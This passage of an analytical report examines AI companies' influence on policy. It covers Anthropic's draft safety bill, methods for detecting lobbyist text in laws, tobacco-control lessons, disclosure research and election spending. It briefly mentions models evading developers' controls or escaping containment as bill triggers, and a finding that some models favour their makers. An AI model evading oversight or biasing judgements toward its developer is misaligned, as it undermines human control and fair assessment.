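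The draft would allow models to be blocked, but only under narrow conditions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), a model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone.

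Safety advocates were angry and compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July that would also override many state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that Anthropic's evaluators could certify themselves, and that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. But Hashim credited the draft with better provisions on companies' security and on models that escape containment.

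On a literal reading, Anthropic's private and public positions are compatible. It had asked for a power to block and for a federal law before any override of state laws, and the draft has both. A researcher rating the draft on InfluenceMap's scale of −2 to +2 would have to choose a baseline. The draft might score +1 compared with having no federal law on AI safety, but −1 compared with the FRONTIER Act. Critics also argued that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic's public and private positions therefore differ mostly in strength, which coders find harder to judge than direction.

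Anthropic's explanations of its draft AI safety bill don't fit together well. In October a spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals" in the policy framework that Anthropic had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported that in December Dario Amodei said some congressional offices had asked for the text, his team had gone beyond its task, and he had not read it. His account may be true, but he had an obvious reason to distance himself from an unpopular document.

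Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests won out over its concern for safety, but also suggests that the company, which the government had targeted, may have wanted to protect itself against officials who might misuse a broad power to block models. The Commerce Department's order in June, which made Anthropic cut off foreign users from two models, gave it some reason to fear this. Either motive could lead a company to write the same clause requiring a court's approval.

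The draft can't settle the matter because Anthropic wrote it for legislators. It shows what the company asked for when it did not expect the public to be reading. To learn why it made that request, a researcher would need the emails in which staff chose that clause over a stronger one, the kind of record in the tobacco archive.

### Documents from lawsuits

Lawsuits have begun to produce a few such records. Authors who sued Meta over copyright obtained internal messages about training its models on LibGen, a library of pirated books. In documents unsealed in January 2025, Meta's staff warned that news coverage of this could "undermine our negotiating position with regulators". This is strong evidence that people at Meta knew the practice could weaken its case for favourable rules, but it does not prove that Meta's legal argument was insincere. The judge ruled for Meta on fair use that June,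 partly because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, made public through Musk's case against OpenAI, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing the technology, and thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. Altman was thus already arguing that the race was unstoppable, with Google as the rival, two years before he told intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project. The email may reflect what he believed, but it was also a pitch to a wealthy man who distrusted Google.

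Neither case was about influence on policy, so the documents mention it only by chance. Each side in a lawsuit also publishes documents that embarrass the other. An archive built from court filings would therefore be biased toward unflattering material, the opposite of the bias in company websites.

### A worked example of text reuse

If a company's wording turns up in a law, the drafters may have had the company's text in front of them. Programs look for shared wording by splitting texts into short, overlapping sequences of words. For example, the phrase "developers shall report every serious incident promptly" contains three five-word sequences, which begin with "developers", "shall" and "report".

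Suppose a draft law has 400 distinct five-word sequences, and 60 of them also appear in one company's submission:

overlap = 60 / 400 = 15%

The other submitters average 2%, or eight sequences. The company's overlap is more than seven times as high. A careful investigator would look for other explanations before concluding, as a journalist might, that the company's lobbyists wrote part of the law.

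Submission length is easy to overlook. If the company sent 10,000 words and the average submitter sent 1,500, the company had many more chances to match. If overlap rose in proportion to length, an ordinary submission of 10,000 words would score about 13%. In practice overlap would rise more slowly, because long texts repeat themselves, so the investigator should compare the company with submitters who wrote about as much.

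The number of submitters matters. If an investigator picks out the highest score among 200 organisations that sent comments, they should compare it with the highest score that chance would produce among 200, not with the average.

The investigator then goes through the 60 matches themselves:

| Check | What the investigator finds | Matches left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock phrases | 24 also appear in dozens of unrelated laws, in phrases such as "for the purposes of this section" | 36 |
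| Common earlier source | 21 more appear in an older state law that both the company and the drafters had borrowed from | 15 |
| Order of dates | 9 more appear in a version of the draft older than the submission, so the company was quoting the drafters | 6 |

The comparison is fair only if the other submissions go through the same filters. The six sequences that remain could all come from one ten-word phrase, because each extra word in a copied passage adds one more sequence. The original 60 could likewise come from a single passage of 64 words, so treating them as 60 separate coincidences would greatly overstate the evidence.

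A program that looks for matches between documents could mistake a common source for influence. The thresholds in Anthropic's draft, 50 people and $1 billion, match those in SB 53, a 2025 California law. If Congress adopted the same thresholds, the program would match the new law to Anthropic's draft, even though both had followed California. But Anthropic had also backed SB 53, so the investigator would then have to ask how those figures got into the California bill.

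Once the investigator has removed the false matches, the effect of a remaining phrase matters more than its length. Even ten words would be worth pursuing if they exempted the company's own products from a rule. The investigator could ask the drafters where the words came from, request their correspondence, and check whether other organisations had proposed them too. However, drafters may adopt a company's definition because it is a good one.

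The method can also miss influence. Each word belongs to at most five sequences, so changing one number in the draft would alter little more than 1% of it. The shorter review period was the clearest sign of company influence on Trump's June 2026 order, but it would barely have changed the measured overlap.

### When shared belief looks like coordination

People who believe the same thing tend to say it in similar ways, even if they have never spoken. Suppose an investigator collects reports from 20 security think tanks and checks how many pairs of them describe AI as a race with China. If each uses the phrase independently with probability *p*, the expected number of matching pairs is:

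matching pairs = *p*² × (20 × 19) / 2

In the general press, perhaps 10% of articles on AI use the phrase, which would give about two matching pairs. If security analysts honestly worry about China and 60% of them use the phrase, there would be 68 matching pairs. An investigator who took the general press as the benchmark would find 36 times as many matches as expected, and might conclude that someone was organising the think tanks. The right benchmark is what people with the same outlook write when they have no company funding. It is difficult to find enough such people in a field where most leading think tanks take money from industry.

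Some evidence does separate influence from independent agreement. Writers who copy from one another also copy mistakes, such as a wrong date or a misquoted figure, that writers who merely agree seldom share. Timing is evidence if several groups publish the same argument in the same week and nothing in the news explains it. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, for example, would explain many articles about Chinese AI that month. A group that abandons an old position soon after getting a new donor is more suspicious than one that has held the same view for ten years.

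Even clear proof of coordination reveals little about whether commenters are sincere. Tran and colleagues found two nearly identical comments, one from a skilled artist and the other from the owner of a small animation business. Both opened by calling the writer an "everyday American" and then attacked the copyright exemptions that OpenAI and Google wanted. Someone had evidently supplied a template. But an animator who is losing clients to AI has good reason to send a letter someone else drafted, and may fully agree with it. Tran and colleagues removed such duplicates before counting citations. A study of campaigns would need to keep them and find out who wrote the template.

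### A monitoring programme

One-off studies capture whatever was in the news at the time, and their authors choose the cases after seeing how things turned out. A standing programme could avoid both problems. It might work as follows:

1. Publish a list of policy decisions and organisations to follow before collecting any data. Include decisions on which the companies disagree, and some that few people are lobbying about.
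2. Save each organisation's submissions, testimony, advertisements and op-eds, with dates, because companies can rewrite their websites.
3. Record who funds whom, from lobbying reports, tax returns, election filings and published grants.
4. Record job moves in both directions between government, companies, think tanks and foundations, with start and end dates.
5. Keep every available version of each law or order, including leaked drafts, and note which versions are missing.
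6. Remove the names from the texts and have two people code each one separately.
7. Publish the rate of disagreement, the mistakes and the cases in which nothing happened.
8. Check whether each policy text moved towards an organisation's position after the organisation made its case, and whether it moved just as far towards those of its rivals.

Some of the data already exist. Tech Influence Watch, a reader-funded site by the writer Molly White, tracks political spending by AI and cryptocurrency companies, their executives and the super PACs they support. On election night in November 2026, White's *Election results* page showed $112 million of super PAC money in the general election, 96% of it in races without a result yet. Citing a copy saved that night without giving the date would mislead readers.

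On the same page, the super PACs' success rate depends on whether it is measured by races or by money. In the earlier primaries for 88 of the seats, they got the result they wanted in 80, or 91%. But only 72% of the money went to the winning side, because a few expensive races went against them. The site also combines AI with crypto, so a programme focused on AI would have to separate the two.

Birhane and colleagues have published a usable coding template, with fields for the date, the mechanism, the passage that supports the label and the coders' joint decision. Coders in a monitoring programme would need a narrower question than whether a text shows capture, such as whether it calls for a longer or shorter review period. Removing a company's name from a text won't always hide who wrote it, since few firms other than Anthropic would write at length about Claude. The programme could therefore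 have coders guess the author of each text and check whether their scores differed when they guessed correctly.

If two people each spent 20 minutes on each of the 2,664 comments in the study by Tran and colleagues, this would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. AI could do much of it, but the companies under study make the best models. Tran and colleagues used models from Google and Anthropic to extract and classify citations, which was fairly safe because deciding whether a source is a news article leaves little room for bias. Judging whether a company's request is reasonable leaves much more, and Finke and Casper found that some models favour their makers. A programme that used AI for such judgements should use models from several companies and have people check a sample.

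Tran and colleagues also set a good example by publishing how often their software erred. It was better at finding citations than at identifying authors' affiliations, missing about a third of those that people had found. The researchers could usually get affiliations from official records instead. Affiliation is what a study of influence most needs to get right, so such a study should report the error rate for each kind of judgement as well as the average.

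Advocacy groups and foundations should be monitored under the same rules as AI companies. A monitor that recorded Nvidia's meetings but not those of the Future of Life Institute would give the false impression that only companies try to influence policy. Of the 38 commenters who cited their own work most, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. Monitors also have funders. The laboratory behind Birhane and colleagues' study receives grants from Luminate and the European AI & Society Fund, which also support groups that campaign for stricter AI rules. The paper discloses the grants, and they are no reason to dismiss its findings, but a programme that recorded Eric Schmidt's donations to think tanks would have to record these grants too.

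## What reduces industry influence, and at what cost?

The tobacco industry's record of deceiving officials led governments to adopt an international rule against the industry's influence on policy. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization (WHO) tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". No other remedy this strict has been in force for so long in so many countries.

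### Keeping an industry out

WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which the treaty's members adopted in 2008, recommend that officials meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, and in public where possible. Under the guidelines, governments should also refuse voluntary agreements with the industry and draft laws it has written, and keep its employees off advisory committees. Officials should sell any tobacco investments, and companies should report their lobbying, philanthropy and political donations.

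Few governments have done most of this. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) checked 24 of the recommendations in 155 countries and gave credit even for partial action. On average, countries had acted on 16% of them, or about four. Most of that came from general ethics laws unrelated to the treaty. New measures usually covered only the health ministry, so a company could take its case to the finance ministry instead. The count may be somewhat low because it relied on governments' patchy reports. *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022) called it a paradox that a rule widely seen as the treaty's foundation had made so little progress.

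The most recent evidence is no better. For the *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025), civil society groups in 100 countries scored their own governments, with higher scores meaning more interference. Scores worsened in 46 of the 90 countries that were also in the 2023 edition and improved in 34. Brunei scored 14, the United States 94 and the Dominican Republic 98. In Slovenia, documents released by an anti-corruption commission showed that members of parliament had copied lobbyists' text into a bill delaying plain cigarette packs. Canada issued guidance in December 2024 that covers about 350,000 officials but exempts members of parliament.

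The index's scorers campaign for tobacco control, with support from Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation, and they partly count policies they dislike as signs of interference. RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025) reported that New Zealand fell from second place to 53rd in two years, largely because a new government repealed a law that would have gradually ended cigarette sales. A government might do that out of conviction rather than industry influence, but in either case protections that took years to build can disappear after one election.

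Countries with less tobacco industry interference tend to have stronger tobacco laws. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 countries and found that each extra point of interference went with a tobacco control score 0.088 points lower on a scale from 6 to 29, so a country ten points worse on interference would score about 0.9 points lower. The study found no significant link between interference and tobacco taxes, which WHO considers the most effective measure. It can't show cause, since a government determined to reduce smoking will probably both pass strict laws and refuse meetings with the industry.

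*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 2025 paper on lessons from tobacco, credits Article 5.3 with helping Britain adopt some of the world's most advanced tobacco policies. But it adds that companies increasingly work through front groups and approach politicians outside health ministries, who know little about the rule.

### Would the same rule suit AI companies?

The case for excluding tobacco firms rests on a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between their interests and public health, because their product kills people who use it as intended. AI companies' interests conflict with the public's on some questions and match them on others. Governments need information that only the companies have, such as what an unreleased model can do. Even tobacco firms became harder to exclude once they invested in e-cigarettes. *Tobacco Industry Engagement in the House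 of Commons* examines the firms' role in a British parliamentary inquiry into e-cigarettes, and notes that such investments could help them regain access to policymakers.

Applied literally to AI, the guidelines would forbid the voluntary agreements under which American and British officials test models before release. They would also have ruled out the "self-policing" accord of September 2026, Anthropic's draft bill, and seats for Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen on the president's science council. The government would lose much less by giving up those last three than by giving up the testing agreements. Guidelines for AI could therefore let companies supply data and testimony in public, but not draft rules or vote on them.

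Industry representatives in expert groups should have to answer questions. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023), a study based partly on interviews, describes an EU expert group in which industry representatives attended a meeting and listened, but would not answer questions from officials or other experts. In other groups, the industry had too large a share of the vote on the year's priorities.

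Under free speech law, an American agency could limit its own meetings with companies, because the US Supreme Court held in 1984 that the right to petition does not oblige officials to listen. Companies could still publish whatever they liked. Elected leaders are harder to restrict because they rarely bind themselves. The phone calls before Trump postponed his AI order in May 2026 went to the president, so a code for civil servants would not have stopped them.

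Exclusion can also be unfair. Philip Morris International, in a passage quoted by WHO (2025), complains that officials misread Article 5.3 and turn away groups with no connection to tobacco. GSTHR's *Tobacco harm reduction and the FCTC* objects that the treaty's meetings are closed to people with slight or long-past industry links, while governments that own tobacco companies attend. GSTHR's publisher has taken grants from a foundation that Philip Morris International financed, but the point is correct about China, whose state-owned company sells 46% of the world's cigarettes. The US government, which bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, would face a similar objection if it excluded chip companies from policymaking.

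### Disclosure

Disclosure leaves companies free to speak and lets audiences judge them. It needs a public record, but only 14 countries in Assunta's index had a register of lobbyists. The United States has one but, unlike Ireland, doesn't require lobbyists to report the result they wanted. If it did, the public could see what Meta sought on chip exports.

Think tanks could name the donors behind each report. Congress could require the same of its witnesses, who must already disclose certain payments from federal and foreign governments before testifying to the House. Opponents object that disclosure exposes donors to retaliation. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights group, to hand over its membership list, and in 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities report their main donors to the state. A rule limited to large gifts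 for policy work would probably be easier to defend.

Readers trust research less when they learn about a conflict of interest. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) randomly varied what they told economists and members of the American public about economics papers' authors. Trust in a paper's findings fell by 28% on average when its authors had a conflict. The researchers also estimated that readers value a conflicted paper 39% less than one known to be free of conflicts.

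The two figures differ because readers already suspect papers that disclose nothing. In a simple version of this reasoning, suppose readers think that a share *q* of such papers have a hidden conflict. If trust in a clean paper is 1, then:

trust when nothing is disclosed = 1 − 0.39*q*

A fall of 28% from that level must end at 0.61, which gives *q* ≈ 0.39. Readers behave as if about four in ten apparently clean papers were conflicted, so honest authors lose about 15% of the trust they deserve. According to ProMarket, only 2% of the economists surveyed believed that their colleagues disclosed conflicts adequately.

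More detailed disclosure helps. Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research* reports that trust fell by about half when a company supplying data had the right to review the results, but rose by 12% when the company had given up that right. AI companies that offer researchers early access to models could also give up the right to review results and disclose that they have done so.

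A 39% discount would have been far too small for the reviews of second-hand smoke, where nearly all the authors with industry ties denied any harm, and too large for OpenAI's warning about its models' hacking ability, which a government test supported. Knowing who funded a claim is a reason to check it, but people often dismiss the claim without checking.

### When disclosure backfires

Disclosure can also make the speaker less honest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators of the value of jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and made a guess. Estimators earned more when their guesses were accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others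 earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this incentive. (Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in full.)

| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average excess over the adviser's own private estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
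| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Disclosure made the conflicted advisers exaggerate more, perhaps because they felt the estimator had been warned, or because they expected scepticism and raised their figures to compensate. Estimators would have had to take another $4 off the advice just to cancel this effect, but people generally did not discount the advice enough.

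A related experiment suggests why. Cain and a colleague asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that whoever had suggested the figure wanted a high answer. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

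In some later experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect or when clients could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments made lying unrealistically obvious, whereas biased doctors usually believe their own advice. Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, with advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

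Disclosure may work better in Washington than it did with strangers in a laboratory, because a lobbyist who meets the same congressional staff every month has a reputation to protect. But an adviser who knows that a jar holds between $10 and $30 has far less room to exaggerate and still sound honest than someone forecasting artificial general intelligence. Disclosure is therefore likely to help least with the claims that are hardest to check.

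One remedy in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) was to show people biased and unbiased advice side by side. A committee could do this by hearing testimony on chip exports from both Nvidia and an expert who has no stake in them. Pairing Nvidia with Anthropic would be a poorer substitute, since both have a commercial interest.

### Money in elections

In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (September 2026), the Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter campaign finance law, counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and other political groups before the midterms. The total includes donations from both OpenAI's leaders and Anthropic, who fund opposing sides. The center wants fuller disclosure, stronger enforcement of the ban on coordination with candidates, and an end to the legal framework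 allowing unlimited spending.

Ending companies' independent election spending would take a constitutional amendment or a change of mind on the Supreme Court, which protected that spending as free speech in *Citizens United* (2010). Eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules in the same case, so disclosure is the more realistic reform. But disclosure rules are hard to enforce. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission, alleging that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network had hidden their spending by paying through shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026)). The commission often deadlocks on such complaints because neither party can hold more than three of its six seats.

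Groups that favour regulation also keep their donors private. Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Like the American Edge Project, it does not have to name its donors, so the sources of the other $60 million can remain private. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised safety groups for this secrecy and also faulted their opponents. The AI company Perplexity, which is barred from election spending as a government contractor, had given $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate entity.

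Some countries, including Canada and Brazil, ban corporate political donations. In America, a ban on company money alone would have done little about the largest AI donations, because many came from individuals such as Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman. It would also leave wealthy advocates on every side with a larger share of the influence. AI money won few close races in 2026, so the main benefit of reform would be letting voters see who was paying.

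### Job moves and private holdings

American law bars senior officials from lobbying their old department for one year, and the most senior for two. It does not stop them from joining a company or telling its lobbyists whom to call. Nepal makes officials wait five years before they join the tobacco industry.

A study of former Senate staff who became lobbyists suggests that a one-year lobbying ban is too short, because their connections kept their value until the senator they had worked for left office. If a former official's contacts stay in government for six years, a one-year ban leaves five years to use them.

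A longer ban would make it harder for the government to recruit experts. Few good engineers would agree to test models for the government for two years if they then had to stay out of the industry for five, because the field would have changed so much by the time they returned. The government could pay people during a shorter wait, as the European Central Bank does for some departing staff. A ban could also remove a useful incentive, since the prospect of an industry job may encourage tougher enforcement. Securities lawyers who later joined defence law firms had generally been tougher enforcers. Letting former staff work in the industry but banning them from contacting their old colleagues in government would avoid much of this damage.

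Rules for people entering government are easier to design, but they work only if officials apply them. The White House waived conflict-of-interest rules for David Sacks. Selling investments to comply with such rules can produce a large tax bill. American law lets many officials postpone the tax, but not part-time "special government employees" such as Sacks. Extending the tax break to them would cost little and would remove one argument for granting waivers.

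### Public money for research

Governments can also pay for research that companies would not. Correcting a bias in funding, though, can cost more than creating it. In the earlier example of 100 researchers, company grants that tripled the output of 30 of them cut the share of papers finding harm from 62% to 46%. To restore it, a public funder would have to triple the output of the other 70 as well:

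(90 × 0.2 + 210 × 0.8) / 300 = 62%

The company paid for 60 extra papers, and the public would have to pay for 140. Funding a few large studies good enough to settle the question would be cheaper.

The Thai Health Promotion Foundation has a secure source of income, a surcharge on tobacco and alcohol taxes, so it does not have to ask the industry for grants or parliament for a new budget each year. *Lessons from the Thai Health Promotion Foundation* reports that a programme the foundation supported produced evidence that informed trade negotiations with the European Union. Campaign Legal Center puts American AI revenue in 2025 at about $41 billion. A 0.1% levy on that revenue would have raised about $41 million, almost four times the yearly value of Open Philanthropy's founding grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

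A levy would tie the research budget to the industry's size, which might make the budget's managers reluctant to recommend anything that would shrink the industry. A government that wants to win an AI race may also choose research projects that assume such a race exists.

Money alone doesn't give academics the computers they need to study large models. The US government began a pilot of a shared national resource for AI researchers in January 2024, but companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, donated much of the computing. Donated computing is better than none, but it leaves researchers dependent on firms they might want to criticise.

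### Official bodies that assess the threat

Governments can check companies' warnings themselves, and several bodies now do:

| Body | Who pays | What it needs from companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | The US government, through the Commerce Department | Voluntary access to unreleased American models |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Voluntary access, sometimes with safeguards removed |
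| International AI Safety Report | The British government, which provides its secretariat | Published research, including the companies' own |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN, mostly from existing resources | Published research, including the companies' own |

The two testing bodies can run their own experiments, but companies could withdraw their access. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without permission because anyone can download them, but it needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased American model. The US government can therefore examine Chinese models more freely than American ones. A law giving testers a right of access would fix this.

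CAISI is also part of a government with its own interests. When the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, the Commerce Department also gave it the job of opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek was eight months behind was carefully made, but it also suited the department's interests.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) warns that closeness to companies risks regulatory capture, and suggests that leaving regulation to other agencies makes it easier for the institutes to work with industry. But an institute without regulatory power cannot act on what it finds. Combining the institutes' work with regulation would put the government's technical experts in the agency that writes the rules, though companies might then share less unless the law compelled them. Hiring is hard for any agency, and *Law Proofing the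 Future* (2026) cites a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise, partly because of pay.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel review evidence but do not test models. They can correct for one company's exaggeration by comparing many studies, but they can't include results companies keep private. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

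The UN panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). It warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. In September the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest on the panel after an investigation found close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, 2026). Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, started in 2025 with money from donors including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt's philanthropy. Readers should be able to see these ties, but they don't make the panel's warnings false, and some of the same donors also support work that would restrict AI companies.

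The tobacco treaty offers a model. Its members agreed to require declarations of tobacco interests from delegates, observers, journalists and members of the public who attend negotiations (Corporate Accountability, 2025). But if the rules demand too much independence, few experts will qualify, since most people who understand advanced AI have worked for a company or taken a grant from someone with a stake in it. Governments also want a say in who sits on an expert panel. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that a panel needs both scientific freedom and political legitimacy to keep its authority.

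### Warning people in advance

Psychologists have tested whether people resist misleading arguments better if they hear about them beforehand, an approach called "inoculation." In 2017, Sander van der Linden and three colleagues published an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans. Telling participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raised their estimate of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. Almost all of that gain disappeared when they then saw a petition presented as evidence that thousands of scientists disagreed.

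A brief warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics preserved about 6.5 points of the gain. A detailed warning, which explained that some signatures on a petition were fake and that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science, preserved about 13 points. The researchers wrote the detailed warning about the same petition that participants were about to see, which few campaigners can do.

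A larger experiment had less encouraging results. Tobia Spampatti and colleagues tested six kinds of inoculation on 6,816 people in 12 countries, then showed them a series of real-world false messages about climate change. The false messages lowered belief in climate change by 0.16 of a standard deviation. The inoculations gave almost no protection, and none of their effects reached 0.2 of a standard deviation. These inoculations were more general and the false claims more varied, which may explain the difference.

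For AI, specific warnings look more promising. A congressional office could tell its staff to expect the claim that a safety rule would let China win, and to ask how long the rule would delay a release and how large the American lead is. The WHO guidelines similarly ask governments to teach officials about the tobacco industry's front groups, but Assunta found little evidence that governments do this.

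Warnings can also make people distrust everything. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to believe:

d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Suppose people believe 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones, so d′ is about 0.59. After a warning, they believe 40% of the false claims but only 63% of the true ones. d′ is still about 0.59, so the warning has made people more suspicious without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham found this pattern in 2023 when they reanalysed studies of online games meant to teach people to recognise fake news.

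Politicians and commentators used OpenAI's June 2026 report on Chinese accounts to cast doubt on genuine local complaints about data centres.
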